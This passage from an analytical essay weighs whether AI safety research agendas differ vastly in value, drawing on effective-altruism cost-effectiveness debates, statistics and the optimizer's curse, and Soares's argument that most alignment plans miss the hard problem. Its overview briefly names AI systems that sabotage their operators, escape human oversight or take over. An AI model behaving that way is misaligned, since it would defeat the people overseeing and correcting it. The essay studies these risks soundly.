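# Are some AI safety research programmes vastly more valuable than others, and what follows for career choice

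## What it means to say that one research programme is worth far more than another

People who want to make advanced artificial intelligence safer often have to choose between doing research and managing it. Suppose an engineer has two job offers. One is to join a small team working on the line of research she thinks is the most promising in the field. The other is to manage ten projects across several lines, some of which she thinks are weak. If lines of research differ only a little in how much they reduce risk, the management job could easily do more good, because a good manager helps all ten projects. If the best line is worth a hundred times the typical one, most of those ten projects may hardly matter, and her choice of line matters more than almost anything else about her career. Many people in AI safety believe the differences are that large, and that choosing the right research is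 therefore more important than doing it well.

AI safety research tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) covers harm from misuse (such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons), harm from malfunction, and loss of control, where AI systems escape human oversight. Arb Research's annual review of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, covers only technical work against large unintended effects of future AI systems, and leaves out misuse and policy. The scope matters because a field that includes both the screening of DNA orders and the philosophy of decision-making will probably contain bigger differences in value than any one part of it.

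### What counts as a programme

A research programme, or agenda, is a line of work with a shared question, a shared method and a shared account of how its results would reduce risk, which several people pursue over years. Arb Research sorted the field's output for the year to November 2025 into about 70 of them. Five give an idea of the range:

- Reverse engineering of neural networks, the core of the field called interpretability: researchers take a trained model apart and work out what computation each part performs.
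- AI control: researchers assume that a model may be working against its operators, and design procedures that get useful work out of it anyway while preventing sabotage.
- Debate: AI systems argue against each other, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend convincingly than false ones.
- Capability evaluations: researchers build tests of whether a model can do some particular thing, such as help with an attack.
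- Agent foundations: researchers look for the mathematics and philosophy (of agency or decision theory, say) that a plan for aligning a superintelligent system might need.

The borders between programmes are loose. According to the *Methodology* page of the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an agenda may be held together by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Its examples range from the tightly organised "circuits" research at the AI company Anthropic to iterative alignment, the routine training of models towards better behaviour, which has hundreds of staff and no leader. It is fairly clear what someone means by the value of the circuits work, but much less clear for iterative alignment. The review is decent for finding out what research exists but poor for judging its quality. The reviewers spent only about two hours on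 each entry, and a reader whose group had an entry commented on the discussion site LessWrong, where the review was also posted, that the entry's three listed titles appeared to have been invented by a language model.

Each programme has a theory of change, the steps by which its results are supposed to lead to lower risk. The theory for unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, is simple. A model picks up dangerous knowledge, about virology for example. Researchers erase it after training, which costs far less than retraining the model, and the model is then less useful to an attacker. This works only if the erasure lasts, and Bengio and colleagues' research priorities still include tests to confirm that nobody can easily train the knowledge back into an openly released model. If the erasure doesn't last, researchers can write excellent papers on unlearning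 for years and reduce the risk from such models very little.

### Several claims in one sentence

"Some programmes are vastly more valuable than others" can mean quite different things, and not all of them give an engineer with two job offers a reason to choose one over the other.

The claim that one research programme is worth far more than another can refer to expected or realised value. A programme's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability on the evidence available beforehand. Its realised value is what it turns out to have been worth. Suppose fifty programmes each have a 2 per cent chance of producing something worth 1,000 units and are otherwise worth nothing. Each has an expected value of 20. Years later, one may turn out to have been worth 1,000 and the other forty-nine nothing, but a newcomer choosing at the start had no reason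 to prefer any of them. A history of lopsided results is therefore not enough to support the advice to choose carefully, because that advice requires programmes to differ in expected value.

The expected value of a research programme also depends on how a person thinks AI will develop. In the LessWrong essay *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis*, a researcher who favours building a theory of "embedded world-models" says the theory will not connect with reality in time if large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, need only more scale to take off. Experts have disagreed on roughly this point. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed seventeen of them in 2023 and early 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be more or less a scaled-up language model with adjustments, and four leaned towards something quite different, though opinions may well have changed since.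 Two careful people who disagree on such a question can put very different values on the same agenda, and both can be reasoning correctly from what they believe.

A programme's average value is its total value divided by the number of people in it, while its marginal value is what the next researcher or dollar contributes. Bengio and colleagues describe a case where the two probably differ. They judge the science on AI-generated sexual abuse images to be comparatively mature, and say the main obstacles lie in standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can easily strip out of a model. Existing research on detecting such images may be worth a great deal, but another researcher on detection may still add little. Someone who can make the safeguards hard to remove might add a lot.

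As a programme grows, its marginal value tends to fall. *Distribution of cost-effectiveness*, an entry on the forum of effective altruism (a movement concerned with how to do the most good), says that additional donations to many charities achieve less as the amount already received grows, so charities would become more and more equal at the margin if donors followed cost-effectiveness. This effect could be strong in research. Suppose the value of a programme grows with the square root of its staff, and programme A is worth ten times as much as programme B when they are the same size. Once A has a hundred times as many people as B, one more person does as much good in either.

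Nobody knows whether safety research follows a square root, and people are not spread across it in that way either. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment and between 10 and 50 on unlearning. AI companies pay for most of the iterative alignment work, and they want well-behaved products whatever the effect on long-term risk, so its larger headcount is weak evidence that adding people there would do more for safety.

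Success can also mislead. Richard Ngo, writing up a public debate with Ben Pace about the value of careers in AI policy, argued that success and impact are often distributed very differently, because someone else would have done the same thing. If Facebook had not become the leading social network, MySpace would have, and Leibniz would have developed calculus without Newton. A job's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes it and what would have happened otherwise. A safety programme with famous results may have brought them forward by only a year. Its impact would then be the value of having those results a year earlier, which could be large if time is short but is not the full value of the results.

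People also tend to credit a programme with what its members achieved. The EA Forum entry attributes the differences among charities in one area to the choice of intervention (bednets or medication against malaria) and how much the charity spends on carrying it out, and reports that effective altruists usually think the choice of intervention matters more. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, likewise tells would-be funders to judge separately how much good a project would do if executed well and how well these particular people would execute it. Outsiders find it hard to separate the two. If a gifted researcher would have done well in any of five programmes, her record is poor evidence about the one she joined, and a newcomer would do better to look for good colleagues than for the best agenda.

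Some programmes may do harm rather than good. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue that work which helps under one idea of alignment can be counterproductive under another. Their example is research to stop language models from "hallucinating", or stating falsehoods as fact. This research is useful to someone who worries that incompetent systems will spread misinformation. But it also makes models more competent, so someone who worries that a highly capable system will one day take over may find it undesirable unless it comes with specific countermeasures. Jha and colleagues trace the disagreement to different beliefs about where the danger comes from, as well as different values, so better experiments on hallucination alone would not settle it.

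The worry also extends beyond work on making models more useful. A reader of the 2025 review wrote that control research seems largely to increase the risk of disaster, by making early warnings less likely. The claim is one sentence in a comment thread, with little argument behind it. If it were true, a skilled manager who helped a control team work faster would do more damage than a clumsy one. When programmes differ in sign and not only in size, a person's effort in the wrong one makes things worse, rather than just being partly wasted.

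### How large is "vastly"?

The spread of a set of programmes is how widely they differ in expected value per unit of resources. People who think the spread is large usually describe the distribution as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Ngo illustrates this by contrasting wealth with height. Most people's wealth is fairly near the median, but the richest have millions of times more, whereas no man is as tall as a hundred others combined.

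The EA Forum entry compares the cost of two kinds of charity, surgery that prevents blindness in a poor country at $20 per person and a guide dog for a blind person in the United States at $40,000. Much of this 2,000-fold difference comes from the gap between rich and poor countries, so the figure should not be applied to programmes within one research field.

The lognormal distribution is a convenient way to put numbers on "vastly". Height roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which each equal step up from the middle adds the same number of centimetres. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of a quantity follows the bell curve, so each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor. That factor depends on sigma (σ), the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of value. A step of one standard deviation multiplies value by about 2.7 if σ = 1, and by about 7.4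 if σ = 2.

On any bell curve the 90th percentile, the point with nine tenths of cases below it, lies 1.28 steps above the middle, and the 10th percentile lies 1.28 steps below. The ratio between a programme at the 90th percentile and one at the 10th is therefore

e^(2 × 1.28 × σ),

which comes to about 13 when σ = 1. The share of all value that the top tenth of programmes holds is Φ(σ − 1.28), where Φ(x) stands for the fraction of a standard bell curve lying below x.

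| σ | 90th-percentile programme compared with 10th | Share of all value in the top tenth | Average programme compared with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3.6 times | about 22% | about 1.1 times |
| 1 | about 13 times | about 39% | about 1.6 times |
| 2 | about 168 times | about 76% | about 7.4 times |

These figures illustrate a scale. They measure nothing about AI safety.

The best choice of programme depends heavily on σ. If σ is 0.5, an engineer should choose a programme at the 10th percentile over one at the 90th if it suits her skills so well that she would be four times as productive there. An advantage of that size is conceivable. If σ is 2, she would have to be 168 times as productive, and personal fit could hardly make that much difference. Most people would probably call a 168-fold gap vast and a 3.6-fold gap ordinary, with a 13-fold gap somewhere in between.

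The table is also relevant to her management offer. If each of the ten projects belonged to a programme drawn at random, there would be about a 65 per cent chance that at least one was in the top tenth. With σ = 2, that project could easily be worth more than the other nine together, and much of the value of her job would depend on whether she could identify it or happened to help it anyway.

A lognormal distribution contains only values greater than zero, so it cannot represent research programmes that do harm or achieve nothing. It is also easy to mistake the spread among teams for the spread among programmes. Suppose programmes differ in value with σ = 1, and teams differ independently in execution, also with σ = 1. The value of a team's work is the product of these two factors, so its sigma is the square root of 1² + 1², or about 1.41. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles is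 then 38-fold for teams but only 13-fold for programmes.

### Jobs that choose or support other people's research

Someone in a programme-management role chooses, funds, shapes or supports research that other people carry out. Three such roles matter most here.

A government programme manager works at a public agency such as DARPA, which funds research for the US military, or the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. The manager helps decide which problems and teams the agency supports, then follows the work. How much freedom managers have to choose varies a good deal between agencies.

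A grantmaker finds, solicits, assesses and recommends projects for a funder. In AI safety, the funder is often philanthropic. According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers also look for founders, propose projects that nobody has started, and advise people after the grant.

A research manager helps researchers plan, carry out and finish their projects, usually without choosing the agenda. The *Research Manager* advertisement from MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, lists giving feedback, driving projects to completion and providing career support among the duties. But a manager warns in *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months* that the title means different things in different places.

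A grantmaker who can recognise the better programmes achieves more when programmes differ widely in value, while a research manager who helps whatever project comes along may gain much less from those differences. The engineer's choice therefore depends on how widely programmes differ and whether anyone can tell in advance which are worth more, and her own preferences cannot settle either question.

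## The general argument over how widely projects with one aim differ

AI safety researchers got the idea that some projects are vastly more valuable than others from people who compare charities. In the early 2010s, some effective altruists often said that some charities were thousands of times as cost-effective as others. Brian Tomasik, an essayist in the movement, thought they were exaggerating, and around the start of 2014 he wrote an essay explaining why.

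He suspected that many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times, and probably by less than 5 times within one field, although elsewhere in the essay he allows 10. These figures refer to marginal expected value, as someone would estimate it after studying a charity for many years, and exclude roughly the worse half of registered charities.

If a programme at the 90th percentile is 5 times as valuable as one at the 10th, σ is only about 0.6. With that spread, an engineer could often choose between safety programmes based on her own strengths. Tomasik draws the same conclusion about fields, arguing that someone with an unusual talent for field A may do more good there than in field B, even if B looks far more valuable on a naive estimate.

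### Reasons to expect modest differences

Every charity has side effects. A health charity saves lives, but it also trains staff, produces research and gets donors interested in global health. A charity that is ten times better at saving lives is unlikely to be ten times better at all of these. Tomasik illustrates this with invented scores. Charity A scores 1,000 on its main purpose and charity B scores 1. On three side effects, A scores 10, 40 and −20, while B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so A is about 147 times better overall rather than 1,000 times.

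An obviously excellent charity will probably also attract other donors, and the next donation then adds less. Tomasik's example is AI safety. In 2014 he guessed that research on controlling advanced AI received about $1 million a year, which made each extra dollar look extraordinarily valuable. But he argued that if the problem was real, mainstream researchers would take it up anyway, and the early work would end up as a tiny part of the total. By late 2017 he thought this had largely come true. He also recognised that early work may be what makes a topic respectable, in which case it was worth a great deal.

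People move between causes too. Suppose 5 per cent of the people who join a weak cause later move to a strong one. Recruiting someone to the weak cause is then worth about 5 per cent as much as recruiting someone to the strong one, even if the weak cause achieves nothing itself. People can also move the other way, so the weak cause may do harm, but Tomasik thinks the two flows are unlikely to cancel exactly. This argument is probably stronger within AI safety, because a researcher can change agenda more easily than an animal charity worker can move into global health.

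Finally, someone who believes she has found an astonishingly valuable idea is probably mistaken. Other people may have rejected it for a reason she hasn't thought of. If the idea is good, the fact that she thought of it suggests that it was fairly easy to think of, and someone else would have had it before long. Tomasik makes an exception for people who have already made several groundbreaking discoveries, such as Einstein. (He has a fifth argument, that people who reason alike make correlated choices. It is aimed at claims that one cause is 10^30 times as important as another, and matters little for comparing two research programmes.)

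Tomasik calls these weak arguments, and none of them holds in every case. They also concern only the size of an effect, not whether it is good or bad. He expects many charities to do net harm, so of two programmes "within a factor of 5" of each other, one could reduce risk while the other increases it by a fifth as much, which would be a very good reason to choose carefully.

His slightly earlier essay *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies the argument to an AI safety organisation. He recalls asking people at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) in 2008 what they were working on that was so important. They described mathematics, philosophy and cognitive science, but nothing sounded even ten times better to him than what good academics were doing. He first concluded that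 the institute's work was unimportant, but later decided that the academics' work was more important than he had realised. He still counted MIRI's work among the best being done.

Eight years after writing the main essay, Tomasik commented that he still thought it was basically correct. He added that his argument would be weaker if a small group of people, identifiable in advance and not already famous, will have far more influence over the future than the rest of society, because larger differences between projects would then be plausible. Many people in AI safety believe something like this about themselves.

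### Do the parts of a project's value add or multiply?

Ben West replied in January 2014 with *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude*. He pointed out that Tomasik adds a charity's effects together, whereas many of a charity's strengths multiply. Better logistics and the ability to reach more people each make everything else the charity does more effective.

Multiplying many factors produces a wide spread even if no single factor is extreme. West compares this with the growth of cities. If a city grows by 10 per cent one year and 5 per cent the next, then shrinks by 2 per cent, its population is multiplied by 1.10 × 1.05 × 0.98. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the sum of many independent random numbers roughly follows a bell curve. City sizes are therefore close to lognormal, with a few enormous cities, even without exceptionally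 talented mayors.

West also simulated charities with ten qualities, each scored at random between 0 and 10. When the scores are added, a charity at the 90th percentile is only about 1.6 times as good as one at the 10th. When the same scores are multiplied, it is about 3,000 times as good.

A simpler example shows where the two men disagree. Suppose one programme has a direct effect of 1,000 and another has a direct effect of 1, and both have a side effect of 100. If the side effect is added to the direct effect, the totals are 1,100 and 101, and the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 11. If it multiplies the direct effect, the totals are 100,000 and 100, and the ratio stays at 1,000.

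West writes impact as I = D × F, where D is the direct effect and F stands for the side effects, and concludes that a thousandfold difference in expected D gives a thousandfold difference in expected impact. The linearity of expectation, which he cites, doesn't justify this step because it applies to sums. The expected value of a product equals the product of the expected values only if D and F are uncorrelated, and the thousandfold ratio holds only if F is also about the same for both charities.

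In the comments under the post, Tomasik accepted that an organisation's own capabilities multiply, because one charity can have twice the work ethic of another, but he denied that its effects on the world multiply much. Suppose the goodness of the world is the level of peace times the level of philosophical progress, and both are at 100. A charity that raises each by 1 raises the product from 10,000 to 10,201. The two separate improvements account for 200 of that gain, and their interaction for 1. No charity can double the amount of peace in the world, so any real charity's effects practically add.

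West then accepted that side effects might add to one another, but argued that they all scale with the direct effect. For example, handing out twice as many bednets should roughly double the resulting extra years of schooling. Tomasik replied that international health charities do not differ a thousandfold in training, media coverage or donor recruitment, however many nets each hands out.

I think both are right, but about different side effects. Side effects that depend on a project's success multiply, while those that come merely from its having staff and money add. Research has both kinds. A research programme's value is close to the product of the steps in its theory of change. Unlearning, for example, helps only if the dangerous knowledge matters, the erasure works, the erasure lasts and developers use it. If any of these is near zero, improving the others hardly helps. Four independent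 factors that each vary with σ = 0.5, a modest spread, give a product with σ = 1, or a 13-fold gap.

The gap could be smaller for two reasons. First, programmes that are strong on one factor may be weak on another. Agenda A might tackle the hardest problem with little chance of success, while agenda B tackles an easier problem that matters less. If two factors each have σ = 1 and their logarithms have a correlation of −0.5, their product has a σ of 1, compared with 1.41 if the factors were independent. Second, programmes that are weak on every factor may attract nobody and disappear, which removes the bottom of the distribution.

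The other kind of side effect can narrow the gap between programmes. A programme that never reduces risk may still teach people machine learning and introduce them to colleagues, and some will go on to better programmes. The gap narrows more when this benefit is large compared with the weaker programme's direct effect. In the example above, a shared benefit of 100 cut the ratio from 1,000 to 11, but a shared benefit of 1 would cut it only to about 500. Our engineer could ask what they would still gain from working on an agenda if it failed. A junior researcher with a good mentor may gain quite a lot.

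The argument that factors multiply is strongest for individual researchers. A researcher's output depends on time, drive, computing power, collaborators, creativity and taste in problems, and even excellent taste produces nothing without time to use it. Few people have all of these, so a small number of researchers may well produce much of the value. Early success also brings better collaborators and more money, which bring more success. This process, called preferential attachment, can turn a small initial advantage into a very large one.

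The choice of problem also matters. One view is that researchers should look for areas where people have recently made progress but nobody yet knows which methods will work. The easy discoveries are gone in settled areas, and researchers in confused ones can't tell whether they are making progress. A good measure of some safety property can make a confused area workable, and many other researchers can then build on it. An example from machine learning shows how much one idea can matter. An early attempt to apply the transformer, the type of network behind language models, to images needed too much computing power to be practical. Researchers at Google then made the method practical by cutting each image into patches and feeding the patches to the network.

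None of this shows that *programmes* differ as widely as people do. If talented researchers are spread fairly evenly, their differences average out in a programme of fifty people. The patches example also compares two approaches to one problem, and a newcomer who had correctly chosen "transformers for images" as her field could still have spent a year on the wrong approach.

### Why large estimates have to shrink

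Even if programmes do differ widely in value, people can only estimate those values, and their estimates contain errors. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained the consequence in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011).

He starts with two restaurants, one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars and another with three reviews averaging 5. Most people would rightly trust the first rating more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handles this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, which was 3.66, so the fewer reviews a beer has, the closer its score stays to that average. Under that formula, three five-star reviews give a score of about 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give about 4.70.

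The same reasoning applies to estimates of how much good something does. A person starts with a prior, meaning a view of how much such things usually differ, and then weighs a new estimate against it. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the formula for GiveWell: if the prior and the error both follow bell curves, the best guess is the average of the two, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. For research programmes it makes sense to apply this to logarithms. If σ is the true spread and τ is the standard deviation of the error on the same scale, the estimated logarithmic advantage of a programme has to be multiplied by

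σ² / (σ² + τ²).

Suppose σ = 1 and τ = 2, so that a fairly ordinary error makes an estimate seven times too high or too low. The multiplier is 1/5. An agenda that looks 100 times as valuable as the typical one is then probably about 100^(1/5), or 2.5, times as valuable, and it has about a 15 per cent chance of being worse than the typical one.

The table gives the adjusted advantage of a programme that looks 100 times better than the typical one.

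| True spread (σ) | Error of 0.5 | Error of 1 | Error of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 10 times | about 2.5 times | about 1.3 times |
| 1 | about 40 times | about 10 times | about 2.5 times |
| 2 | about 76 times | about 40 times | about 10 times |

The multiplier equals ρ², where ρ, the accuracy of selection, is the correlation between the logarithms of the estimates and of the true values. With σ = 1 and τ = 2, ρ is about 0.45. That would be a respectable correlation in many fields, but it still reduces an estimated ratio of 100 to 2.5.

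If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them does not change their order, so the engineer should still prefer the agenda that looks best, other things being equal. But she should give up less for it than the original estimate suggests, since a better manager or a better fit elsewhere can easily outweigh a 2.5-fold advantage. When some estimates are noisier than others, the order can change too. With σ = 1, a tenfold advantage based on good evidence (an error of 0.5) shrinks only to about 6.3, and ranks above the 100-fold advantage based on a guess.

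Karnofsky was partly answering people who said that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because any imaginable chance of success would outweigh everything else. In his simplest model, the value of an action is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If someone claims that an action has value X, but the claim is so rough that its error is also about X, the adjusted value is X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so the more extravagant claim deserves less weight. The result depends on his assumption that extreme values are almost impossible, which people who believe in heavy tails dispute.

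Choosing the best-looking of many options makes the problem worse. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if no single estimate is biased. In their simplest example, which the EA Forum entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all truly worth 0, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is, on average, 0.85 too high.

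There are far more than three safety agendas. If seventy programmes were equally valuable, and the errors in estimating their value had a standard deviation of 2 on the logarithmic scale, the one with the highest estimate would typically appear more than a hundred times as valuable as it was. Someone who surveyed the field and found one agenda that looked far better than the rest would therefore have learned less than she thought. Real differences between programmes reduce this effect. In a 2007 correction to some of their figures, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the expected disappointment falls as the true values move further apart.

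The optimizer's curse also applies to choices made without explicit calculation. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) describes a donor who compares funding opportunities by how he feels about them, and notes that his thinking still involves uncertainty, possible bias and something like optimisation. The same is true of a researcher who talks to five friends and joins the agenda that excited her most.

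Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting estimates towards a prior, which they call disciplined scepticism, but the prior is hard to find. GiveWell admits in its post that BeerAdvocate gave no formal reason for adding ten imaginary reviews instead of one or a hundred, and that BeerAdvocate's rankings changed dramatically when it changed the number. With charities, it isn't even clear what to average over. A safety agenda could be compared with other safety agendas, research in general or attempts to prevent disasters. The method is also circular, because the right amount of shrinking depends on σ, the quantity in dispute. With an error of 2, the same 100-fold estimate shrinks to 1.3 for someone who believes σ is 0.5 and to 10 for someone who believes it is 2, and each can take the result as confirming their belief.

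### The evidence from health programmes

One way to avoid this circularity is to measure the spread in a field with better data. Michael Dickens tried this in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*. He took the cost-effectiveness estimates for 93 global health interventions from the report *Disease Control Priorities 3*, measured in years of healthy life per dollar, and tested which kind of distribution the estimates fit.

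In a power law, the share of cases above a given value falls by a constant factor each time the value doubles. That factor depends on a parameter, alpha (α), and a lower α means a fatter tail. Dickens found an α of about 1.11, which means that about 46 per cent of the cases above any given value are also above twice that value. In a pure power law with that α, the top tenth of interventions would hold about 80 per cent of the total value.

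The data fitted the power law well (p = 0.79, where a low p-value would have counted against the fit). But they fitted a lognormal distribution just as well (p = 0.96), so the title is too strong, as a commenter pointed out. A bell curve did not fit at all.

Whether the distribution is a power law or a lognormal matters most when an option looks extreme. On a logarithmic scale, a power law with an α of 1.11 has about the same spread as a lognormal with σ = 1. Yet if the errors in estimates have a standard deviation of 1 on that scale, an option that looks 100 times better than the typical one is probably about 33 times better under the power law and only 10 times better under the lognormal. The 93 cases include too few extreme ones to tell which distribution is right.

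Errors in the estimates also make the tail look fatter than it is, because interventions with favourable errors rise to the top of the list. This is the optimizer's curse again. Dickens generated true values from a power law, multiplied each by a random error and fitted the results. With errors of about 50 per cent, a true α of 1.15 produced the observed 1.11. With errors of about 100 per cent, a true α of 1.8 produced the same figure. Very small errors, of 20 per cent, pushed the fitted figure slightly the other way. The top tenth would hold about 74 per cent of the value at an α of 1.15, but only about 36 per cent at 1.8, which is close to its share under the lognormal with σ = 1.

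So the conclusion depends on how bad the health estimates are, and there are reasons to doubt them. In a 2010 exchange that Karnofsky quotes, Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge donations, defended a deworming charity. He cited a figure of $3.40 per year of healthy life from the previous edition of the same report, and argued that the charity would still do very well even if a quarter of its money achieved nothing. GiveWell then found errors in that edition's deworming estimate. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* describes major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates for aid.

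A commenter on Dickens's post gave a more extreme example, estimating that one project to improve the welfare of farmed shrimp was 64,300 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. When he replaced his own assumptions about the intensity of pain with ones taken mainly from Ambitious Impact, a charity incubator, his estimate fell by a factor of about 1,300.

I think the health data are decent evidence that interventions with one broad aim can differ by more than Tomasik's factor of 5, but poor evidence about AI safety. Health researchers can count deaths and cases of disease, whereas nobody can yet count the catastrophes that an interpretability programme prevented. Errors in judging safety programmes are therefore probably much larger, so if a survey found that experts gave wildly different values to different agendas, it would overstate the true spread by more than the health data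 do. The health data also cover interventions against many diseases, so they span more than a single field.

### Success, impact and high-variance strategies

The 2018 debate between Ben Pace and Richard Ngo applied this dispute to careers in AI risk. By Ngo's account, which Pace endorsed as broadly accurate, Pace argued that small groups have been able to achieve far more extreme results since the industrial revolution than before it. He concluded that people should put serious effort into high-variance strategies, which usually fail but occasionally succeed enormously. He also argued that AI policy is a poor place to look for such successes or to learn the mindset they require.

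Ngo's main reply was that success differs from impact, because a rival would often have done much the same. The literature on the optimizer's curse contains an example. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a paper that appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's, overlapped with it heavily and used the same kind of statistical analysis. Smith and Winkler's paper apparently gave the phenomenon its name, while the later paper had been cited three times in twenty years. The blogger thinks the first paper was better, but if it had never existed, people might have read the second instead. The two papers differ much more in their success than in what they contributed.

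A reader of *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*, the LessWrong copy of Ngo's write-up, objected that replacements are not always equivalent. A company's early decisions determine which users it attracts, and once it depends on those users it can't easily change course, so a rival that grew just as large might have turned out quite differently. The reader admitted having no convincing example. Something similar could still happen in research if the first workable safety method became a standard that everyone had to build on.

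Ngo also argued that if high-variance strategies worked so well, entrepreneurs would have found most of them already. He saw a tension between this argument and his belief that a small group was having a large influence on extinction risk. He responded by separating the goal from the strategy. A start-up with a crazy idea should usually still raise money and hire people in the ordinary way, and people who have found an unusually important problem can likewise pursue it by ordinary means. He withdrew one part of his historical case, the claim that information technology had done little for productivity, when a commenter pointed to the growth of the 1990s.

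Pace's advice depends on project outcomes having a longer tail on the good side than on the bad. He thought they did, because most projects do nothing and a few solve important problems. One reader disagreed, saying that many small, passionate groups had changed the world for the worse. Another gave revolutions and perhaps OpenAI as further examples. If the bad tail is as long as the good one, a high-variance strategy risks other people's safety.

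Another commenter suggested that the value of variance depends on humanity's current prospects of survival. Suppose humanity survives if a safety score ends up above zero. If the expected score is −1, with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of survival is about 16 per cent, and doubling the standard deviation raises it to about 31 per cent. If the expected score is +1, the same change lowers the chance from about 84 to 69 per cent. Pessimists therefore have a reason to favour more variance that optimists lack. Someone replied that raising the probability of survival is good whatever the starting point, which is true but doesn't address whether more variance would raise it.

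Ngo and Pace's underlying disagreement was about whether the main obstacle was finding a technical solution to AI safety or implementing it well. Ngo thought researchers would probably find a solution, but put the chance of the careful oversight it would need at perhaps 50 per cent. Pace thought a technical solution improbable, but expected people to implement it well if anyone found one. Someone who shares Pace's view should expect a few technical programmes to account for nearly all the value and most to be worth very little. On Ngo's view, several technical programmes could be good enough, and the larger differences in value may lie in the work of getting their results used.

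## The claim that most safety agendas miss the hard part of the problem

Some researchers think humanity's survival depends on solving one central technical problem. They think most AI safety programmes don't address this problem and are therefore worth almost nothing. If they are right, a few programmes hold nearly all the value, and it hardly matters how well anyone carries out the rest.

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI reviews more than ten plans for alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, and explains why he expects most of them to fail. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), John Wentworth takes the failure for granted and asks what caused it.

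### The argument, premise by premise

Soares's reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. At some point an AI system's abilities will start to generalise far beyond its training, and it will quickly become dangerously capable in many new areas. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn".
2. The system's good behaviour will not generalise equally well.
3. Humanity therefore needs a way to aim a highly capable system at a chosen goal, so that the aim survives the change.
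4. Most research plans would not provide this even if they achieved everything they set out to do.
5. Most research plans therefore do almost nothing to prevent disaster.

The conclusion goes further than Soares does. He endorses work on other real problems and thinks better interpretability tools would help whatever plan eventually works. He also says solving the central problem is necessary but not sufficient.

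Soares's main evidence that AI systems' abilities will outpace their good behaviour is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants. Then human abilities grew very fast, largely through culture and books rather than genes, and people used them to invent birth control. Soares expects AI systems to gain many of their abilities outside training too, with nothing comparable to keep their goals in place.

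To show how little anyone knows about aiming a powerful AI at a goal, Soares imagines one whose makers want it to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define, and the makers don't need the AI to accept correction. They could train it to make diamond-like things in many settings, but Soares thinks it would still end up pursuing some other goal once its abilities increased sharply.

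One plan he considers is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. But truth is much harder to define than diamond. Anyone who could keep a vastly capable system truthful would already know how to keep it aimed at a chosen goal, which is the problem the plan was supposed to help with.

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is an attempt to train one AI system, the reporter, to reveal what another system knows. Soares thinks the other system may gain abilities by routes that training can't easily correct, and may start to think in concepts the reporter can't read. If the reporter becomes capable enough to keep up, people need a way to keep it honest, so they again face the problem of making an AI truthful. A defender of ELK replied that this only amounts to saying ELK might not work.

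Other plans are meant to avoid the problem. Eric Drexler proposes dividing AI into narrow services, none of which pursues goals of its own. Soares expects that either the services will be too weak to matter or at least one will be capable enough to need aligning.

Wentworth's own programme is one of the few that Soares thinks would address the problem if it succeeded. Its aim is to find "natural abstractions", concepts that any capable mind would find useful, which might let people understand even an alien mind. Soares doubts that it will succeed, but says he would be more hopeful if there were a hundred fairly independent agendas of this kind. If each had, say, a 2 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 87 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for five agendas.

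Even someone who accepts the whole argument gets little help in choosing among the programmes that address the hard problem. Soares also guesses that theoretical work of the kind MIRI supports would take a century to produce enough understanding at the pace of the decade before 2022, so a programme can address the right problem and still have almost no chance of finishing in time.

Soares presents his objections as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers. He warns that he has probably misunderstood some of their plans, and he did not get comments from most of the people he names. He has not become more hopeful since. A reader of his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, summarised part of its argument as the claim that no alignment plan works even on paper.

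The premise that abilities will jump suddenly now looks weaker. In *What just happened?*, a history of the field online by August 2026, Richard Ngo judges that Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team, was right to expect abilities to rise much more slowly than Yudkowsky originally predicted. A slower rise gives people more chances to notice that something is going wrong, but it doesn't show that good behaviour generalises as well as ability. Soares said in 2022 that he did not expect much more warning than people already had, so the good behaviour of today's models is only weak evidence against his view.

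### Why researchers might choose the wrong problems

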